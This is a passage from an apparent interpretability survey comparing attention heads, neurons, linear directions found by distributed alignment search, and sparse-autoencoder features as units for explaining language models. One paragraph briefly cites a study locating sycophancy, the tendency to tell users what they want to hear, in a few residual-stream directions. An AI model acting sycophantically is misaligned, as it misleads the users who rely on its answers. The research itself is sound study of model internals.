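‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + … + ‖d_12‖),

the length of its piece divided by the total length of all the pieces. For each head, they then read examples of text that activated the ten features with the highest shares.

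All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads (9.7%). Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, four had two clear groups of features, and the remaining 118 had more varied roles. Some of the 14 heads may also have other roles, since a head's less prominent roles could easily be missing from just ten features.

The count also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 (layer 5, head 10) responded to the topic of a passage and promoted related words. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues note that it could equally be a general "context" head. There is also a circularity, because the survey uses one unit, SAE features, to assess another, heads. If the SAEs split a single broad operation into many narrow features, a head with one role will seem to have several.

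For this reason, Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 without an SAE. Its top features had suggested two unrelated roles. One was copying digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". The other was predicting the jumbled characters at the end of a web address, such as a shortened picture link. They built a synthetic dataset for each task, ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 10, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. They compared it only with other heads in its layer, but that is enough to show it is involved in both. *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists the same head as a backup for copying names in sentences like the Mary-and-John example, so it has at least three known uses.

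A study that begins with a single task is likely to miss this. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays a head's behavior across ordinary text, and revisits heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied on narrow prompts. One head, known for helping to measure the width of a line of text, does so by attending from one line break to the previous one. But it also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" when it has split "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into three separate clusters, one for each behavior.

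Another head had seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It appears to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, in dialogues and classification tasks as well as in quizzes. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single role, broader than its name suggested. Narrow data can therefore mislead by hiding a head's other roles or by showing only one instance of a general role.

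### One function, several heads

The converse problem is that several heads may share a function. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the storage of many concepts in few neurons. It is possible because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. At position i, an attention layer adds

Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) Wₕ xⱼ

to the stream, where Aₕ(i, j) is head h's attention weight from position i to position j, xⱼ is the input at j, and Wₕ combines the head's value and output matrices. Training acts on the total and leaves the division among heads open.

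Suppose two heads attend to the same token, and one writes u + w while the other writes u − w, so the layer writes 2u. Each head examined alone seems to write something that includes an unrelated w. Ablating the first head leaves u − w, so the ablation shows half of the real effect, along with a side effect that never occurs in the intact model.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for shared functions by training a replacement for each attention layer. In Pythia-160M, the replacement has about 6,000 small heads in place of the original 12, and only 64 are active at any token. Each small head can write along only one direction. He and colleagues counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each small head's output.

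Their headline figure is that about 25% of the learned heads are spread over several original ones, but their detailed breakdown gives a higher share. About half come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. One learned head, which performs induction only for "you", draws almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7. In a patching test of induction in general, head 5.0 had more than six times the effect of head 5.7. The relative contributions of the original heads can therefore be quite different for one word than for induction as a whole.

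These shares depend partly on the method. Luger and colleagues point out that operations such as copying need many output directions, so limiting each learned unit to one direction splits these operations across many units. The replacement also left at least 11% of the variance unexplained in He and colleagues' tests of different designs.

In *Progress on Attention*, from Anthropic's 2025 research notes, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer, letting each feature use any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they tied every feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked unrelated tokens. Some advantage was expected because a dictionary that can mix heads has more freedom, but this advantage is large.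 They also found that an SAE trained jointly on layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, which suggests that functions can be spread over layers too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds weaker evidence from the weights, reporting that most of the components learned from the query and key matrices had some weight in every head of a layer.

Jermyn and colleagues concluded that attention superposition is real, but Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two groups used different standards of evidence. Jermyn and colleagues relied on how well whole dictionaries fit, while Luger and colleagues required a particular behavior that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The "you" example probably doesn't meet the second standard,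 because both of its original heads perform induction on their own.

Luger and colleagues also distinguish superposition from a head having several roles. A neuron writes along one direction, so later layers can only distinguish its meanings by using other neurons' outputs. A head can write in many dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small) and can reserve different directions for different roles. Luger and colleagues have not determined which of the two applies to the line-width head.

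A controlled experiment shows that when several attention heads share a function, it may not be visible in any one of them. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained transformers on artificial sequences generated by several independent processes, for which the correct computation is known in advance. The models kept the processes in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream but did not always assign each process its own heads. Some heads specialized, some worked together on one process, and some served several, depending on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The researchers combined each head's attention with what it wrote into each subspace, and found that heads that looked meaningless alone could together perform exactly the predicted computation.

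The same mismatch can occur in a language model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one of them, adding a few directions to the residual stream reproduced nearly all of the behavior, yet the model had no head dedicated to it. This behavior would therefore have looked diffuse in a search through heads but compact in a search through directions.

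### What head-level claims can still establish

Defenders of heads can concede most of this and still rely on many head-level measurements. Head 10.2 has been measured to matter more for copying digits than any other head in its layer, and that stays true however many other functions the head has. A head's direct contribution to a logit on a given prompt also stays valid, since it is one term in an exact sum. But when a head has several functions, it is harder to infer its general role from such measurements. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes this point about ablation, which can show that a head is important without showing which of its functions made it so.

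Claims about groups of heads are even safer. Only heads move information between positions, so if "Sally" influences the prediction at the second "Aunt", that influence must pass through some set of heads. A researcher who patches a whole attention layer tests the heads' summed output, which does not depend on how the computation is divided among them. The result is less precise, because it identifies the layer and position but not the mechanism.

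Researchers also find some of the same roles when they change the unit of analysis. The induction features that Jermyn and colleagues found relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, even though the dictionary could combine any heads. Luger and colleagues expect the right units of attention to resemble heads, perhaps with fewer dimensions.

A negative result deserves less trust, because a head whose ablation changes nothing may have a backup or may supply a small part of a function that many heads share. A head's label is also reliable only for the kind of text used to test it, as Kamath and colleagues warn about the labels in their own diagrams. For example, removing head 10.2 to stop GPT-2 small from copying digits would also make it worse at completing web addresses.

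## The case for neurons

Like attention heads, neurons are exact parts of the model, and a researcher can study them without training anything. They are also a much finer unit. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads but 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 MLP blocks.

Even so, most researchers who traced fine-grained circuits came to prefer learned features. One reason was polysemanticity, which makes a neuron circuit hard to read. The other was that when Marks and colleagues built circuits for the same behavior from neurons and from SAE features, the feature circuits were far smaller.

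### The comparison that counted against neurons

The behavior was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Three other sets of prompts use longer sentences. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the verb must agree with "secretaries" even though "cars" is closer.

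In Pythia-70M, a feature circuit of about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the Pythia SAE features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

A practical test supported the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. They abandoned the same procedure for neurons because they could interpret essentially none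 of them. Ablating the 55 most harmful neurons, even with balanced data used to pick them, raised accuracy to only 75.5%.

As Marks and colleagues noted, the node counts favored features in one respect, because a feature circuit could include an SAE's error term as a single node even though that term is a whole vector. When they removed the error terms from the residual stream, the feature circuits performed much worse.

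### Which vector contains the neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They gave every unit at every token position an attribution score, took the k highest-scoring units as the circuit, and plotted faithfulness and completeness for different values of k.

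Arora and colleagues mainly changed what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues had used single coordinates of the vectors on which they trained their SAEs: the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, and the residual stream. That was a natural choice because it compares the same vector with and without a dictionary, but none of those vectors has a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues tested these coordinates too, and added the MLP block's hidden activations, which do have a privileged basis. Circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

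The gap can arise even when the computation is the same. Suppose a single neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the vector it writes has 4,096 coordinates that contribute equally to the logit difference. A circuit of hidden activations needs one unit to capture this effect, while a circuit of output coordinates needs 2,048 to recover half of it. The attribution scores in Llama fit this picture. Hidden activations had more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few of them added up to a large effect. The top-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top-scoring hidden activations were spread more evenly through the model.

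The original result therefore holds for the units that Marks and colleagues tested, but it provides little evidence about neurons in the stricter sense. The same doubt applies to their classifier experiment, whose uninterpretable "neurons" were also coordinates of this kind.

### A better search for the same circuits

With hidden activations, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. Arora and colleagues had first ranked units by integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues did, and then switched to relevance patching.

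Relevance patching computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model. For a given prompt, it treats the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalization step and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants. The copy is then linear, except where an MLP block multiplies two expansions of its input. There the method halves the gradient, because the product would otherwise be counted twice. For example, if the two expansions give 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second, a total of 12. Halving brings the total back to 6, so the scores passed to earlier layers still add up to the effect they are meant to explain.

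With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE features of the MLP outputs. The new method improved the SAE circuits for MLP outputs only slightly, and those for the residual stream not at all. (The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Attention also runs normally throughout, so the result concerns only the MLP blocks' share of the task.)

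The simplified copy affects only the ranking, since Arora and colleagues ran every ablation on the original model. The 200-neuron circuits were therefore already in the model, but integrated gradients had not ranked their neurons highly enough. The size of a circuit found this way is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, so a large circuit is weak evidence against a unit unless the search was good.

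Independent evidence suggests that relevance patching searches well. *RelP* reports that its scores matched the effects of real patching more closely than attribution patching scores did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues also tested it on circuits made of connections between heads and MLP blocks, measuring how far faithfulness fell short of 1 on average across circuit sizes. The shortfall was 0.08 for relevance patching and 0.16 for the version of integrated gradients used in the agreement experiments. It was also 0.08 for plain attribution patching, so part of the improvement may come from dropping an unusually weak method.

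The results were similar on Gemma 2, though neurons matched SAEs less closely. Arora and colleagues tested the 2B model with SAEs of two sizes and the 9B model with one. In the 2B model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but they describe the neuron circuits as "competitive" with SAE circuits rather than equal. Gemma 2 2B is still an important check because it is one of the two models in which Marks and colleagues had found the large gap, and the SAEs came from the same public collection. Most of the apparent advantage of features in that model seems to have come from the choice of vector.

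### Working without a dictionary

If neurons and features give circuits of similar size, other considerations matter more, such as reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues stress that neurons leave none. In the Pythia-70M SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error was 1–15% of the variance, and removing the error terms did enough damage to show that they can contain information the model needs. A circuit that relies on error terms is partly unexplained. A neuron circuit can also omit something important, but everything it omits is another neuron that researchers can examine.

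Neurons also make it easier to follow a model through training. A researcher who uses SAEs has to train a new one for each saved version of the model, or show that an old one still fits. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement neurons across saved versions of Pythia-1b. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but its circuit kept changing. At each stage, they looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject noun that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for the model's preference. This set had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 were still in the set at the end of training.

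Yao and colleagues then pruned the final circuit and found that 18 neurons and one attention head could carry most of the agreement signal. The pruned circuit also worked on other sentence types and on sentences from Wikipedia. The count of 18 is not directly comparable with the 200 neurons in Llama, because Yao and colleagues were looking for the main route and Arora and colleagues for nearly the whole MLP contribution. But the result supports the same conclusion in another model family. The attention head moves the subject's grammatical number to the position of the verb, which the neurons cannot do.

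### Reading a neuron circuit

A circuit of 200 neurons is small for a model with hundreds of thousands, but Arora and colleagues concede that it is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem, because even starting from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) reports that neurons depend on sparse, structured subsets of earlier neurons and attention outputs, so simpler diagrams may be possible.

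Arora and colleagues labeled neurons with descriptions that a language model had written from text samples. These descriptions can miss what a neuron does in the circuit. For example, the neuron with the highest score at the subject noun, number 12,056 in layer 19, can take positive or negative values. Its description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for the positive values and "direct references to objects or concepts" for the negative ones. When Arora and colleagues read the text samples themselves, they found that the negative values occur on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Someone who relied on the description alone would have thought the most important neuron at that position was irrelevant to agreement.

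Arora and colleagues also did some of the selection by hand. In their case studies, which include a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they removed 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many token positions. They did not do this in the agreement benchmark. The choice seems reasonable, because a later study used a numerical rule to look for such neurons and found some of the same ones. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) set aside any neuron that was among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Of the four such neurons they name in their main example, three are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed.

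### Beyond agreement

Agreement is a single task that researchers chose in advance. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons without specifying any behavior. On each of about ten million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

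They then tested the groups on ten million other prompts. The two main requirements were that ablating the group changed the model's prediction substantially, and that keeping the group while ablating the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely intact. They always kept the constantly influential neurons. They measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

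One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping them and four constantly influential neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053. The six contribute unequally but can partly compensate for one another. One neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect by itself. Yet when Shilov and colleagues kept only this group and then removed any one member, including the layer 14 neuron, the prediction hardly changed. Removing that neuron together with two others did far more damage. As with backup heads, testing these neurons one at a time would understate their importance.

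Across all the groups, 10.3% of prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a small group could explain, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of prompts, a single group explained the contribution of at least 12 layers. Shilov and colleagues do not treat these figures as upper limits, because their method covers only the last token and can miss groups.

The results also suggest that agreement is a favorable test for neurons. In an automatic classification, only 2.9% of the groups concerned grammar, but they covered 15.3% of the prompts that any classified group explained. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model gains most from dedicating neurons to computations that are frequent and need a precise answer, which describes agreement well. For a rarer or vaguer behavior, 200 neurons may not be enough.

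### What learned dictionaries add

A study by dictionary-learning researchers supports much of the case for neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, meaning that each read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as one neuron. These copies were a minority of the features in most dictionaries, but they accounted for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers.

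The copies were also the most reliable part of the dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in the second run. For comparison, the layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. Depending on the dictionary's size, between 48% and 78% of the recurring features were copies of neurons. In a public transcoder for the same layer, the copies alone reproduced the MLP block's response to small input changes as accurately as the full dictionary did. The other features alone reproduced it very poorly.

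They also replaced MLP blocks with simplified versions that kept only the most active neurons. With a trained linear correction to the output, these versions kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the blocks' outputs more accurately. Transcoders therefore seem to use some of their capacity on details that hardly affect the model's behavior. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, so replacing a block with neurons still requires some extra training.

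Features did better at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the unit was active on that phrase in the text that activated the unit most. This was true for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when the comparison used only the strongest activations, but harder when it included weaker ones. The polysemanticity objection therefore still applies to much of a neuron's activation range.

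A dictionary can isolate a concept even when the active neurons are not specific to it. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units. But ablating the three neurons to remove "red" would also disrupt whatever else they represent.

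## The case for directions and subspaces

A list of what each neuron represents will omit "red" if three polysemantic neurons represent it only in combination. A direction can capture such a concept because it can be a weighted combination of any number of neurons. According to the linear representation view, models generally store each concept as a line or multidimensional subspace in activation space, which heads and neurons read from and write to. If so, a concept need not match any part that the architecture defines.

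Blocks read the residual stream by taking dot products with fixed directions, so information stored along a direction is available to the next block in a single step. The stream also has no privileged coordinates, so searching only along its axes would be arbitrary. A search over directions still includes every neuron, since each neuron is a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace the idea to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1986 described concepts in neural networks as linear structures. They list studies that rely on it to examine arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax in language models.

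### Finding a direction

The method that takes the least compute is the difference of means, which subtracts one average activation from another, as in the example of Italian and French landmarks. Another is a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates to predict whether a prompt has some property. The probe's weights also form a direction.

The difference of means and the best probe's direction can differ. Suppose an activation has the coordinates h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, where c is 1 or −1 depending on the property and n is unrelated noise. The averages for the two values of c differ only in h₁, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise, so it points along (1, −1). The right direction to patch depends on what later layers read. If they read h₁ alone, patching along (1, 0) transfers the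 whole change in c, while patching along (1, −1) transfers half of it. If they read h₁ − h₂, patching along (1, −1) transfers c exactly, while patching along (1, 0) also transfers noise.

Neither method tests what information later layers use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress this limit for probes in *Position*. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But those activations may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer could encode something else that influences both.

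### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that chooses directions by their effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, called a high-level causal model, with a named intermediate variable. For two-digit addition, the variable could be the carry, which is 1 if the units digits add up to more than 9.
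2. The researcher pairs a base prompt with a source prompt and works out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source. If the base is 17 + 25 (carry 1) and the source is 30 + 47 (carry 0), the answer changes from 42 to 32.
3. The network processes both prompts, which gives activations h_b and h_s at a chosen layer and token. The researcher replaces h_b with h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), where the columns of P are k perpendicular vectors of length 1. This copies the source's position within the k-dimensional subspace and leaves the rest of h_b alone. If k is 1, it is the same as patching a single direction.
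4. Gradient descent adjusts P so that the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network and the altered algorithm agree.

The researcher has to set k in advance, although *Boundless DAS*, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

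Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Suppose the variable is the first input, x₁, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). The algorithm takes x₁ = 1 from the source and keeps x₂ = 1 from the base, so the output should be "true". The hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying only h₁ from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is "false". Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34), the direction in which x₁ moves the hidden state, gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is "true".

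There are 16 possible pairs of base and source. Patching along v gives the right answer on all 16, and copying h₁ does so on 15. Leaving the hidden state unchanged succeeds on 12, because the right answer often stays the same. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no better than not patching, and scores from different sets of pairs are not directly comparable.

This network has no nonlinearity, so nothing privileges its hidden axes. Geiger and colleagues also tested a network with three ReLU layers, whose neurons do form a privileged basis. It had to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an accuracy of up to 1.00, where chance is about 0.5.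 A search through groups of adjacent neurons reached only 0.60. The neurons closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73, so the search had missed better groups and 0.60 understates what neurons can do. But 0.73 is still far below 1.00, which suggests that training can spread a variable over many neurons even when the basis is privileged.

Researchers can misidentify what a subspace represents even when it scores perfectly. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace of 256 dimensions scored 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But when they ran DAS again inside that subspace, they found a representation of word identity, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace evidently stored the two words, from which the model could later compute their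 relation. The same test found no comparable representation in the equality network, where the subspace seems to represent equality itself.

### Known variables in language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Part of the benchmark compares how well different units isolate a known variable, using multiple-choice questions about colors and school science, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and sentences like the Mary-and-John example. Each task uses only some of the four models, which are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small.

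DAS constructs directions for each variable. For plain coordinates and SAE features, the researchers instead trained a mask to select the most useful ones from a fixed list. As a baseline, they copied the whole vector.

In multiple-choice questions, they distinguished the position of the right option from its letter. Suppose the right option comes second in the source, and the second option in the base has the letter C. Patching the position should make the model answer C, whatever letter the source used. Patching the letter should make it give the source's letter. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

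| Variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colors | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right option, colors | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right option, science | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the right option, science | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
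| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

In every row, DAS ranks first, followed by plain coordinates, SAE features and the whole vector. Across all models, DAS had a higher average than plain coordinates in 17 of the 18 comparisons that use this measure. The exception was the carry in Gemma, where every method performed at chance. Plain coordinates beat SAE features in all 16 comparisons that included both. DAS was also best on the Mary-and-John sentences, which the benchmark scores by prediction error.

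The best-layer scores are closer and include some reversals. For instance, copying the whole vector transfers the letter of the correct option perfectly at some layer, because the letter only has to be separated from the position at layers where the vector carries both. Directions are most useful when one vector holds several variables and a researcher wants to change only one of them.

DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same objective that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its scores as a target for methods that don't know the variable in advance. The comparison between coordinates and SAE features is more even, because the same kind of mask selects both. However, most of these coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the result does not show how MLP neurons would compare with SAE features. The accuracy formula also has no term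 for mask size, so a mask that selects thousands of coordinates can score as well as one that selects ten.

### Directions inside an attention head

An attention weight shows how strongly a head attends to a token but not why. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing the space of queries and keys into subspaces. Their method extends the difference of means from single vectors to pairs. For a chosen property, they average the matrix qkᵀ over pairs in which the key k matches the query q, then subtract the average over pairs in which it does not. They design the prompts so that other properties cancel out.

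A singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The dimension of the subspace is the number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size. The method uses averages and requires no training.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that put nine objects in labeled boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. An attention head can find the box by the object's name or by its place in the list. Of a head's 128 dimensions, the place usually took two or three and the name nine or ten. They then swapped the coordinates of two boxes' keys within a subspace, using the same projection as DAS. Swapping either the place or the name moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had negligible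 effects.

They also examined heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one dimension. Swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention, so these heads must also use other information.

These results are more precise than "this head finds the right box", because they separate two mechanisms within one head. But the researcher has to choose the properties in advance, and the network may divide them differently. Lee and colleagues saw this in small attention heads trained on artificial data. Heads with enough dimensions split each variable into independent parts, but heads with too few packed the variables into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the variables' true dimensions.

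### Variables that do not lie on a line

Some variables need more than one dimension. Values arranged in a circle, for example, cannot keep their distances on a line. This is an objection to assigning each concept a single direction, but not to the broader linear view, since a subspace can contain a circle. The researcher must then find the right number of dimensions, and a subspace that is too large may include other variables.

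Curved or tangled representations pose a more serious problem. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe small recurrent networks that memorize sequences in "onion" form. Each symbol has a direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines the order of magnitude along that direction. With positions scaled by 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, A is stored as 1.01 units along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. Both occurrences of A lie on the same line, so no subspace contains the first symbol alone.

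At the time, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly. This supports the linear view somewhat, but less than it seems to, because most of the studies they list searched only for linear representations.

### What happens without the linear restriction

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the DAS test becomes uninformative if the search can also use curved representations. DAS in effect rotates the activations, swaps some coordinates and rotates back. Extending it to curved representations means replacing the rotation with any invertible function, called an alignment map. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some alignment map matches the two with perfect accuracy.

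An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table under two main assumptions: different inputs produce different hidden states, and some hidden state leads to each possible output. The map identifies the input from its hidden state and sets one coordinate to the value the algorithm's variable would have. If swapping that coordinate produces a new combination of coordinates, the inverse map can send it to a hidden state that yields the algorithm's answer. If the swap changes nothing, the network gives its usual answer, which is correct because the network solves the task. The perfect score therefore gives no information about how the network solves the task, because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

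Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like the Mary-and-John example and an algorithm whose variable is the order of the names. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm to Pythia models with random weights at 100% accuracy, although those models cannot do the task.

Defenders of the method can reply that this is overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, with accuracy that rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But linearity does not completely solve the problem, since Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS can score above chance on a random network if the hidden layer is much wider than the input. Tests on new kinds of input and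 on untrained networks are therefore useful controls even for linear maps.

Restricting DAS to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and DAS cannot verify that assumption. If DAS fails, the variable may be absent or stored nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues considered both explanations for the low scores on the carry. A more flexible map may not settle which explanation is right. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) retested the carry in Llama 3.1 8B and allowed the map to stretch and skew two dimensions after the rotation. They could then control the tens digit, but concluded that the map had joined two unrelated directions.

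The choice of maps can change where a variable appears to be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network can agree with an algorithm under interventions even if the agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Sutter and colleagues found that, in their own version of the equality network, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in all three layers with nonlinear ones. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the equalities are accessible only in the earlier layers, while one using nonlinear maps would have no reason to prefer any layer.

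## The case for features learned by sparse autoencoders

Distributed alignment search can only find variables that a researcher has already written into an algorithm, but a model may use many that nobody has thought of. An SAE learns its directions from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

### How researchers train a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list f of feature activations:

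f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero and allows no negative ones. A decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions in these amounts, plus a constant, to give the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one site, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f),

where S is larger the less sparse f is, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. The language model itself does not change.

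Without the sparsity term, the dictionary would have many equally good ways to rebuild the same activation. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, five properties share two dimensions. An activation of length 1 toward one corner equals 1 times that corner's direction, but it also equals 1.62 times the sum of the two neighboring directions. The coefficients add up to 1 in the first description and 3.24 in the second, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the first. The first is also the correct description if the properties rarely occur together.

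The types of SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs usually penalize the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), which also shrinks the activations of features that should be on. TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

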